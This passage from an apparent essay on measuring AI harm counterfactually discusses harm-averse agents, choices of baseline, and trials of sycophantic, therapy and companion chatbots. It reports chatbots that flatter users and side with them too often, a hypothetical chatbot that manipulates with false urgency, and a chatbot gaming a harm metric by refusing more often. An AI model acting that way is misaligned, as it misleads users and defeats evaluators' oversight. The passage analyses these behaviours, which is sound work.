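The weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent ignores harm. By the theorem, maximising this quantity is the same as maximising expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm, so an agent with λ = 1 needs two units of extra benefit to accept one unit of extra harm. With λ = 1 and survival measured in percentage points, treatment 1 scores 80 and treatment 2 scores 80 − 10 = 70.

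The harm penalty can lead an agent to choose a treatment that saves fewer patients. Suppose chemists improve treatment 2 so that only 15% of patients are allergic. Survival rises to 85%, and expected harm falls to 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The improved drug scores 85 − 7.5λ against treatment 1's 80, so an agent prefers it only if λ is below two-thirds. An agent with λ = 1 would still choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die. Setting λ above 0 means accepting trades like this one.

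Another of their examples shows that harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice invests $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the size of the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have got, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

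| Assistant's action | Expected return | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply it by 20 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Make the clever trade | $110 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel it | $80 | $31 | $51 |

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. The usual remedy in finance is to penalise variance, but an assistant that does so never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger, in which case Alice loses the gains she would probably have made. The clever trade leaves the market's ups and downs unchanged, but the formula still penalises the assistant for them, even though it didn't cause them.

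A harm-averse assistant makes the clever trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, because the expected benefit is 13 times the expected harm. Few people would want an assistant that gambled this way with their savings. This is partly a fault of the example, which measures Alice's utility in dollars, even though losing $2,000 could hurt her far more than gaining $2,000 would help. But the example also shows that a penalty for harm doesn't replace an accurate account of what the user cares about. Richens and colleagues warn that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly or rely on a mistaken model of the world.

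### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that no method of penalising bad outcomes without a causal model works everywhere. In the medical example, a developer could count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, but that fix would fail in some other settings.

They call an objective "factual" if it scores an agent using only the situation, the action and the outcome. Rewards based on human feedback usually have this form. An action is needlessly harmful (their term is "strictly harmful") if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that every factual objective will permit a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains from scratch in the changed environment. The harm-penalised objective never permits one, for any λ above 0.

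The main assumption is that outcomes matter. There must be a situation where the default action and at least two others overlap in value, meaning that the best result of each is better for the user than the worst result of any other. This rules out cases like a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. The proof also assumes a single decision and no hidden common causes of the action and the outcome.

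A variation on the medical example shows why the theorem holds. Two drugs, X and Y, each kill the 20% of patients who are allergic to them and cure everyone else, and half of all patients would die untreated. Allergy to Y is unrelated to robustness, so Y always has an expected harm of 10%. In one town, everyone who is allergic to X is robust, so X has an expected harm of 20%. In another town, nobody who is allergic to X is robust, so X harms no one. Survival is 80% for both drugs in both towns, so a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in each. Favouring X is needlessly harmful in the first town, and favouring Y is needlessly harmful in the second. If the objective ranks the drugs equally, the agent could still choose the more harmful one.

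Richens and colleagues consider the consequences profound because standard machine learning uses factual objectives. The theorem is less alarming than that suggests, since it establishes only that a bad change exists, not that one is likely. The proof also restricts which actions the agent can choose. Without that restriction, an objective that always favoured the default action would never be needlessly harmful, because the default action causes no harm compared with itself, though such an agent would be useless. The harm-penalised objective keeps its guarantee only if the agent has a correct causal model of the changed environment. In the two towns, the agent would need to know who is both allergic and robust, which it can't learn from the survival figures.

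In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove a related limit, that observers cannot work out from an AI system's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its own decisions to be. Two systems could behave identically in every test and still differ in what they believe about the harm.

### How much effect a safer choice costs

Richens and colleagues also tried the penalty on a realistic problem, choosing a dose of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a statistical model of how patients' symptoms respond to the dose, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was no drug, so harm meant that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without it. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. Lowering it slightly cut the expected harm by half and the average effect by 0.2%, and lowering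 it further cut the harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%. Harm fell much faster than the average effect because the average effect hardly changes near the best dose, while patients' responses become more varied as the dose rises.

The 90% reduction is small in absolute terms because the expected harm was already tiny. With the parameters Richens and colleagues report, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Even a weight of λ = 100 only lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. The calculation leaves out side effects, a common reason for preferring a lower dose.

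Reducing harm lowered the average outcome more in a recent study of repeated decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, begin with four imaginary patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Operating both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but on average leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first stage gives 29 and leaves a quarter worse off. Li and colleagues then trained treatment policies on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. They defined the harm rate as the estimated chance that a treatment turned out worse for the patient than a reference treatment. This rate was 26.8% for a policy that ignored harm and 8.1% for one trained with a moderate penalty for harm. The average outcome also fell from 6.06 to 5.11, a substantial loss of 16%, though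 Li and colleagues call the outcomes comparable. The safer policy still did better on both measures than the treatment choices in the original records.

### Counting patients and measuring losses

The penalty in the HIV study depends on how often treatment makes patients worse off, but not on how much worse off they are. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that this can make preferences between options circular. They rank six possible results of tuberculosis treatment from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects), and imagine three options.

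| Option | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients at 1, 5/6 at 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 at 2, 1/2 at 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 at 3, 1/6 at 6 | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment does, so a doctor who chooses by counting how many patients do better would switch to them. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do, so the doctor would switch again. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, even though each switch looked like an improvement.

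The circle appears because the doctor treats small and large losses alike and changes the default at each step. Richens and colleagues' definition measures the size of each loss. If the default also stays fixed, every option gets a single harm-penalised score, and ranking the options by those scores can't produce a circle.

A fixed default also avoids a puzzle that Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise for the philosophical version of the account. They think an act that harms someone shouldn't leave her much better off than an alternative that would benefit her, but the account allows this. Suppose a chatbot gives a reply that leaves a user at 100 points, and would otherwise have given one that left her at 110. That reply harms her. If it gives a reply that leaves her at 10, and would otherwise have given one that left her at 0, that reply benefits her, though she ends up 90 points worse off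 than after the harmful one. Feit objects that their argument relies on a questionable way of reasoning about counterfactuals, which Carlson and colleagues deny. With a fixed default, an evaluator compares both replies with the same alternative, so the puzzle doesn't arise.

Sawant and Stensrud would go further and call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. By that standard, neither treatment in Richens and colleagues' example is harmful, and the two are equally good. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a patient who doesn't know whether they are robust or allergic has a 20% chance of dying with either treatment, and it is hard to see why they should care which group the deaths come from. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. If so, this may be because doctors don't want to kill people who would have lived, which has more to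 do with the doctors' responsibility than with the patients' welfare.

The case for a positive λ is partly moral, and people can reasonably reject it. The case for using this comparison to measure harm after the event doesn't depend on λ. If a robust patient took treatment 2 and died, the treatment killed that patient, and an average across all patients can't show that.

### Refusals, warnings and averages

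For chatbot evaluations, the biggest change is that doing nothing can now count as harm. Compared with a system that warns D about the symptom, one that stays silent leaves D 226 points worse off. Similarly, if a helpful reply would have raised the depressed user's five weeks from −3 to +1, the chatbot's refusal to talk scores 5 × 4 = 20 points of harm. Both results depend on using a helpful system as the default. If the default is no AI at all, the silence and the refusal both score 0.

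Some philosophers object to counting a failure to help as a harm, as in the case of the golf clubs that Alice didn't give Bob. Klocksiem answers by distinguishing between a harm occurring and an agent having done harm. The depressed user could then suffer a harm even if the chatbot didn't do it. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this answer. Without settling this dispute, an evaluator can adopt the distinction by reporting losses from refusals and omissions separately from losses that the system's replies caused. If the results leave out losses from refusals and omissions, a chatbot can improve its score by refusing more often.

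A painful truth, however, can count in a system's favour under the comparative score. D's warning scores as a benefit despite the fear it caused, so training on this score would not teach a model to keep quiet about the symptom. Needless brutality would still count as harm. With the gentler warning, D would have been frightened for only one week and D's total would have been 293 instead of 286, so the warning D received did a harm of 7 compared with the gentler one.

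An average effect of zero can also hide harm. Suppose a companion app makes 500 of its 1,000 users better off by 20 points each and the other 500 worse off by 20. The average effect is zero, the same as for an app that made no difference to anyone, but the app has done 10,000 points of harm. The strong antibiotics in Sawant and Stensrud's example also have an average effect of zero, although they leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would. If a trial reports only the difference between two group averages, readers can't tell whether a product is harmless or helps half of its users and harms the rest.

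## Choosing what to compare with

User A's score of 14 comes from comparing the cruel reply with no reply, which would have given A a hundred weeks at +3. Suppose a thoughtful reply would have given A a hundred weeks at +4. Compared with that reply, the cruel one harmed A by 400 − 286 = 114. Suppose also that the previous version of the system would have sent a crueller reply, leaving A at −4 for five weeks. A's total would then have been 5 × (−4) + 95 × 3 = 265, so compared with its predecessor, the new system benefited A by 21.

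A lives through the same hundred weeks in all three calculations, but the harm to A is 14, 114 or −21 depending on the baseline. The harm is undefined until the evaluator chooses a baseline.

### Which baseline for which question

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| No AI | Is the user better off for having used the system at all? |
| A refusal | Should the system have answered this request? |
| The previous model | Did the update make things better or worse? |
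| A safer design | How much of the harm could the developer have avoided? |
| A search engine | Does the system inform people better than the tool it replaces? |
| A friend | Is the user better off confiding in the system than in someone they know? |
| A professional | Can the system do a doctor's or therapist's job? |

These are all reasonable questions, but some of the baselines need more detail before anyone can use them. For "no AI", the evaluator has to specify what the user does instead, which could be calling a sister or lying awake. A refusal is different from no AI because the user has already asked for help and may feel rejected or try another chatbot. A safer design has to be one that somebody could build, since we can always imagine a better reply than the one the user got.

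Using the previous model as the baseline can hide a slow decline. If each release leaves users 2 points worse off than the one before, ten releases leave them 20 points worse off, but each comparison shows a harm of only 2 points.

### Failures to help

If the baseline is a helpful alternative, every failure to help counts as a harm. Philosophers call this the omission problem. In the standard example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, and most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him.

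Richens and colleagues propose that duties can set the default action in cases like this. Alice has no obligation to give Bob the clubs, so the default is that she keeps them. She does keep them, and an action can't do harm compared with itself, so she does Bob no harm. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms Bob by whatever they are worth to him.

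They apply the same reasoning to a patient who goes untreated and dies. If a doctor was supposed to give the patient treatment 1, which cures 60% of patients, the default is treatment and the doctor's inaction caused an expected harm of 0.6, counting a death as 1. If a bystander with no duty of care did nothing, the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. The inaction and the death are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the doctor had a duty of care.

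So this proposal brings moral judgement into the measurement. The chatbot's refusal to talk to the depressed user, for example, scores 20 if the chatbot had a duty to help and 0 if it didn't. A company that sells its chatbot as a therapist presumably owes this user more than a company that sells help with spreadsheets, but people will disagree about how much is owed when the chatbot is general-purpose, so two evaluators who agree on every fact about the user's life could still report different scores.

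The comparison can also be circular. If a chatbot's main duty is to avoid harming its users, an evaluator can't use that duty to find out what harms them. Bob's case avoids this problem because his payment creates a duty that doesn't depend on any theory of harm.

Duties sometimes give the wrong default. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is whatever duty requires, the treatment did no harm, because it was the default. Richens and colleagues say the natural comparison is with no treatment, which gives a harm above 0. They treat the default as part of the question, so whoever asks whether an action did harm has to choose it, just as the designers of a drug trial choose between a placebo and an existing treatment.

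That seems right, and it suggests a way to keep the moral judgement out of the data. An evaluator can estimate how the user would have fared after a helpful reply, after a refusal and without the chatbot, and publish all three estimates. Readers who disagree about what the chatbot owed the user can then compare the actual outcome with whichever baseline they think is right. This takes more work, because each baseline needs its own evidence.

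Always comparing with whatever would have been best for the person avoids the choice, but it can hide a difference in harm between two treatments. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, even though it never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived treatment 2, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Treatment 2 also gets 16%, because four-fifths of the patients it kills would have survived treatment 1. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 had an expected harm of 0% and treatment 2 had 10%.

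### Worse than either, or worse than both

Knox and colleagues count people as harmed by an AI companion if they are worse off overall than they would have been "in either of these counterfactual worlds", meaning without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. They probably mean worse off than in at least one of these worlds, because in their example of the jealous companion they treat the comparison with a better-designed one as enough. But the phrase could also mean worse off than in both, just as someone "taller than either of her brothers" is taller than both.

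Let W be the user's welfare with the companion, N their welfare without it, and R their welfare with the more responsible design. Knox and colleagues don't give a formula for the size of a harm, but the natural ones are

worse than at least one: harm = max(0, the higher of N and R − W)

worse than both: harm = max(0, the lower of N and R − W).

| User | W | N | R | Worse than at least one | Worse than both |
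|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, and helped a little | +2 | +1 | +3 | Harm of 1 | No harm |
| Would drift away from friends with any companion | +1 | +3 | +1 | Harm of 2 | No harm |
| Isolated by a jealous companion | 0 | +2 | +3 | Harm of 3 | Harm of 2 |

The second user's case shows the problem with "both". This person would be much better off without an AI companion, but "both" does not count this as harm by the developer, because a responsible competitor's product would have been just as bad. If AI companions were bad for people however well designed, this reading would never count the best available product as harmful.

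The problem with "at least one" is that it counts the first user as harmed by a companion that improved their life. Knox and colleagues say that they don't count failures to benefit as harms, because the same failure might occur in the counterfactual world too. That reason doesn't apply to the first user, who would have done better with the more responsible design. Knox and colleagues could still exclude the case as a mere failure to benefit. But then only users who are worse off than they would have been without a companion count as harmed, and the second baseline no longer affects who has been harmed.

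Reporting the two comparisons separately is clearer. The first user gained 1 point a week from having the companion and lost 1 point a week because the developer didn't build a better one. The first number is useful to someone deciding whether to use the app, and the second to someone deciding what to require of its developer.

### Sycophantic chatbots

Researchers running trials with human participants also have to choose a baseline, which is the control group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they concluded that sycophancy is widespread and harmful.

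In the first part, 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. The humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and some professional advice columnists. One set of questions came from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected posts in which the forum's verdict went against the user, so the humans sided with the user in 0% of these cases by design. The models sided with the user in 51%.

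In the most realistic experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The control group talked to a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Afterwards, on a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the control group did, and they were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

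The experiment therefore measures the difference between the effects of a chatbot that takes the user's side and one that condemns the user. The percentages in the paper imply that people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference. If they would have averaged 5.2, it had no effect on average, and the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also write that uncritical affirmation may leave users worse off than if they had never asked for advice. That could be true, but testing it would require a group that didn't ask for advice.

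It is also unclear which group was better off. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right. Talking them into an apology they didn't owe would not obviously make them better off. Less willingness to make amends may be worse for the other person in the conflict, but that isn't harm to the user.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), makes the point about control groups and adds that most people with a personal problem talk to a partner or a friend, not to Reddit or a chatbot instructed to condemn them. The partner or friend may well be more sycophantic than either. Tappin says that nobody has made this comparison, and doesn't claim that friends are worse.

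### Therapy and a waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Some used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list for it. Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more among the Therabot users, at both four and eight weeks.

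Tappin reports that critics objected to the waiting list because being on one may make symptoms worse. Knowing that you could be getting help and aren't is stressful, and people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. Suppose that Therabot's users improve by 6 points on some scale, people on the waiting list by 2, people who have never heard of the trial by 3, and people who see a therapist by 7. Therabot then has a benefit of 4 points compared with the waiting list, a benefit of 3 compared with never having heard of the trial, and a harm of 1 compared with seeing a therapist. These numbers are invented, but the trial can't rule them out, because it measured only the first two groups.

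Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients typically rate theirs with a therapist, but this doesn't show that Therabot works as well as therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length, and for a control group that does something other than wait.

One argument for comparing Therabot with a waiting list is that a therapist isn't a realistic alternative for many people. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson, one of the researchers, says that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. For someone who would otherwise get no help, comparing Therabot with a therapist would make it look worse than it is.

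The chatbot side of the comparison also needs a careful description. During the trial, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore compared human-supervised use of Therabot with waiting, and the result might not apply to the same chatbot without supervision.

### Loneliness and four ways to spend fifteen minutes

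*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) includes an experiment with several baselines, which is unusual. The 2024 working paper gives the details. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale, spent 15 minutes on an activity and rated it again. Some talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, and their loneliness fell by 6.76 points. The last column below subtracts each other group's change from that figure.

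| Alternative | Change in loneliness | Chatbot's effect compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.91 | 11.67 points less lonely |
| Watching YouTube | −3.07 | 3.69 points less lonely |
| Chatting online with a stranger | −7.11 | 0.35 points lonelier |

Depending on the comparison, the same 15 minutes with the chatbot had a large benefit, a small one or roughly none. Much of the benefit in the first row arises because people became lonelier when they sat alone with their thoughts. The researchers emphasise that loneliness fell significantly with the chatbot but not with YouTube. That doesn't establish that the chatbot was better, since the YouTube group had only 37 people and its drop narrowly missed significance. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that they believed was human, and their loneliness fell by 9.87 points.

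The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited for failing a comprehension question at the end. Tappin warns that such exclusions can bias the results, although the working paper reports similar findings with those people included.

A second experiment shows why an evaluator needs a baseline even when the same people give ratings before and after. For a week, one group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only answered the daily questions about loneliness. Between the second day and the fifth, loneliness after the chats fell by 4 points, from 32.9 to 28.9, but the control group's loneliness also fell by 4 points, from 37.1 to 33.1. Without the control group, the first drop would have looked like evidence that the chatbot's benefits build up over time. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring, even without the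 chatbot. The evidence for the chatbot is the gap between the groups, which was about 4 points, didn't grow, and was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

None of these experiments compared using the chatbot with spending an evening with friends or family, the alternative that people who worry about AI companions usually have in mind.

### What people would otherwise have done

Tappin concludes from studies like these that no baseline is correct in itself, but if the goal is to learn how chatbots affect individuals and society, the right one is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. Results on other topics also depend on the baseline. In experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT had more accurate beliefs afterward than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. Compared with texts by expert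 bodies such as the World Health Organization, chatbots did better in some studies and worse in others. Chatbots built to persuade have a large effect compared with no message, a smaller one compared with a written message, and an uncertain one compared with a video advert.

Tappin notes that most of the studies on beliefs used older versions of ChatGPT, and today's models might beat a search engine. He mainly proposes that researchers find out what chatbot use is replacing, and for whom. This is hard because browsing records miss what people do offline and surveys depend on memory. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time diaries and experiments in which people give up an app for a while.

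Even with perfect data, this baseline can make a careless system look good if its users have poor alternatives. Suppose two people use the same companion app and both end up at +1. Without it, one would have been alone at 0, and the other would have been with friends at +3. The app gets a benefit of 1 for the first user and a harm of 2 for the second, so a company could raise its score without improving the app, by marketing to isolated people. Comparing the app with a safer design would show how much better off the first user could be.

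The other limit is that chatbots can change the alternatives. Tappin mentions that the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot. Suppose a week with a friend's company is worth +3, a week with a chatbot's is worth +2 and a week alone is worth 0. The first people to switch to chatbots lose 1 point a week. Once nearly everyone has switched, anyone who gives up their chatbot will be alone, so each user's chatbot counts as a benefit of 2 points a week. But each user is 1 point a week worse off than before chatbots existed. An evaluator who scores users one at a time, against what each would do today, will miss this loss. Detecting it requires a comparison between whole communities, or with the past.

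### Ranking models

Developers often compare a new model with the current one and release it if most people do better with it. In Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example, a doctor who follows the same rule switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Each switch benefits at least half of the patients, but at least two-thirds end up worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

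The "at least" is there because no trial can show how the same patient would do with two treatments. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of them and leave the other half with a drug-resistant infection. The trial's results would be the same whether the patients who would have died without treatment are all among the cured or all among those with the resistant infection. In the first case, exactly half of the patients gain. In the second, the patients who would have died also gain, because they are alive, so the total is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

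The same thing could happen with three versions of a chatbot and three equally large groups of users. The numbers are weekly welfare.

| Users | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Group Q | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Group R | +5 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Version 2 is better than version 1 for groups P and Q, and version 3 is better than version 2 for groups P and R. Each update helps two-thirds of users, so a developer who counts winners would approve both. But version 3 is worse than version 1 for two-thirds of users, and total welfare has halved. Counting winners gives R's loss of 4 points no more weight than P's gain of 1.

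Measuring gains and losses against one fixed baseline removes the circle, but evaluators may still disagree on the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud try two scales for their tuberculosis outcomes, both running from 0 for death to 10 for a cure without side effects. On one, a latent infection is worth 5, and strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, ahead of weak antibiotics at 5 and no treatment at 4.2. On the other, a latent infection is worth 8, and the order reverses, with no treatment at 6.7, weak antibiotics at 5.8 and strong antibiotics at 5. They add that a suitable scale could produce any order of the three. For chatbots, it is therefore important to decide how bad a month of dependence is compared with a day of panic before ranking anything.

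The choice of baseline can also change how models rank, but only if the evaluator ignores benefits. When gains offset losses, a model's score is the baseline total minus the model's total, so a different baseline moves every model's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. But suppose the evaluator counts only losses, and model X leaves one user with a total of 290 and another with 310, while model Y leaves them with 300 and 298. Against a baseline of 300 for each user, X does 10 points of harm and Y does 2. Against a baseline of 320, X does 30 + 10 = 40 and Y does 20 + 22 = 42, so X now ranks as less harmful. A developer that publishes only the harms can therefore choose a baseline that favours its own product.

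### The comparison in the EU AI Act

The choice of baseline also has legal consequences. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. According to Tappin, the ban can apply under the official guidelines even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. But Tappin found nothing in the Act or the guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" refers to, or how a regulator should work it out.

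Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency to sell someone a useless supplement, and they stop taking their medicine. They would have kept taking the medicine if they had never used the chatbot, but they might still have bought the supplement from an honest version of it, because a friendly, fluent sales pitch can work without tricks. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, instructing the chatbot to manipulate people made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. A regulator who compared such a chatbot with no chatbot would find that it had changed people's decisions, but one who compared it with an honest version might find that the manipulation had changed nothing.

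The wording favours the honest version as the baseline, because the techniques themselves must cause the decision, and using the chatbot is not enough. That reading would make cases harder to prove, because the regulator would need evidence about a version of the product that may never have existed. It would also leave the harm without a baseline, since "otherwise" applies only to the decision. A court would still have to decide whether significant harm means that the person ended up badly off or worse off than they would have been. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement case that had tested either question.

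## Harm that would have happened anyway

User E's comparative score is 0 even though the system's answer killed them, because a website would have led to the same death that evening. This is preemption, where one event causes a bad result that another would otherwise have caused. In overdetermination, both causes operate at once and either would have been enough, as when two fires reach a house together.

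The philosopher Ben Bradley considers the two most serious problems for theories of harm to be preemption and distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit. In his example of preemption, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the simple counterfactual comparison the heart attack did him no harm. In a 2012 passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Bradley concludes that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with "other more well-behaved notions".

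An evaluator could follow this advice by reporting how much welfare each user lost, what killed them and how the system behaved, without calling any of it harm. But laws use the word "harm", so somebody has to decide whether it covers E. Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act.

### Holding the back-up cause fixed

Richens and colleagues keep the comparison but restrict which effects it counts. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Alice's theft has two effects: Bob loses his clubs, and Eve doesn't rob him. In the simple comparison, the second effect cancels the first. Path-specific harm counts only effects along chosen causal paths and holds everything on the other paths at its actual value. Eve did not actually rob Bob, so the comparison removes Alice's theft without adding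 Eve's. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

The same method works for E. Let A = 1 if the system gives the wrong answer, and S = 1 if E follows the website. E looks at the website only if the system's answer hasn't already killed them, so S = 1 − A. E dies if either A or S is 1. Suppose E would have had a hundred weeks at +3, like B, without either answer.

| Calculation | A | S | E's total welfare | Harm |
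|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simple comparison | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path-specific comparison | 0 | 0 (held fixed) | 300 | 300 |

E now has the same score as B, which seems right because the same answer killed both of them. The drawback is that the last row describes a life E would not have had even without that answer.

Path-specific scores also don't add up to the total. The direct harm is 300, the indirect harm through the website is 0, and the total harm is 0. The indirect harm is 0 because, if the system's answer still has its direct effect, E dies whether or not the website acts. An evaluator who publishes all three scores should not present the direct and indirect harm as a breakdown of the total.

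### Which paths count

Someone still has to decide which paths to include. Richens and colleagues show this with two cases that have identical equations.

In one case, Bob has $2 and two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following him. Alice steals $1, which alerts Bob and prevents Eve from stealing both dollars. In another case, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her but can shoot Bob, who then dies painlessly. In both cases, Bob's best outcome scores 2, the outcome Alice brings about scores 1, and the one Eve would have brought about scores 0. If Eve's inaction is held fixed, Bob would have had 2 without Alice, so she does 1 unit of harm in each case, but if nothing is held fixed, Eve would have left him with 0, so Alice does 1 unit of good.

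Most people think Alice harms Bob in the theft case, and many think she doesn't in the shooting case. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by using the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting. They justify using total harm for the shooting by saying that Alice fired to prevent the torture. But then the harm to Bob depends on Alice's reasons, which is odd for a measure of Bob's welfare. Her reasons seem more relevant to whether she wronged him. A chatbot's reasons would be even harder to establish.

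A fixed rule would avoid such choices. Richens and colleagues suggest excluding causal paths that run through other people's actions when the question is how harmful an act is in itself. As a general rule, this would give the wrong result for user D, because the warning saved D's life through a doctor's treatment. If we hold the treatment fixed and remove the warning, D gets a hundred weeks at +3 without the two weeks of fear. By this rule, the warning did 300 − 286 = 14 points of harm, as much as the cruel reply did to A.

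Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers make similar choices whenever they measure the effect of a treatment. For example, if the untreated patients in a trial receive extra care, the treatment's total benefit includes the loss of that care, while its direct benefit leaves it out. A researcher can reasonably ask about either. This reply is fair if the evaluator states the choice in advance, but less reassuring if a company chooses the paths after seeing the results.

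### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues want one definition that works without a choice of paths. They begin by replacing the but-for test, on which an event causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Their substitute is a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern, one of the three. An event, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome, rather than a different outcome, if:

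- **AC1:** the event and the outcome both happened;
- **AC2:** there is some set of facts such that, if the alternative had replaced the event while those facts stayed as they actually were, the different outcome would have followed;
- **AC3:** the event contains no unnecessary parts.

The set of facts held fixed in AC2 can be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test. Nobody has to choose the set, because an event counts as a cause if any set works. For E, one set that works contains only the fact that the website killed nobody.

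An event then harms a person if:

- **H1:** the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility, a level of welfare chosen in advance;
- **H2:** the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Strict harm has a further condition:

- **H3:** with the alternative in place and nothing held fixed, the person would have done at least as well as they actually did.

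Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount. If u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome, u(o′) the utility of the better one and d the default utility, then

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

If several alternatives or sets of facts qualify, the largest result counts. The "min" stops the score from including more than the person could expect or more than was possible. In their example, Alice owes a waiter a customary tip of $20 but has only $5 in her wallet. If she leaves $1, the harm is 5 − 1 = $4. If she had $30, the harm would be 20 − 1 = $19, because the waiter had no claim to the other $10.

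The example of a self-driving car shows how the conditions work together. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it is on course to hit in 8 seconds. Its designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, the driver. The crash injures him, but much less than hitting the vehicle would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0.5 to hitting the fence, 0 to hitting the vehicle and 1 to escaping unhurt. The default utility is also 1.

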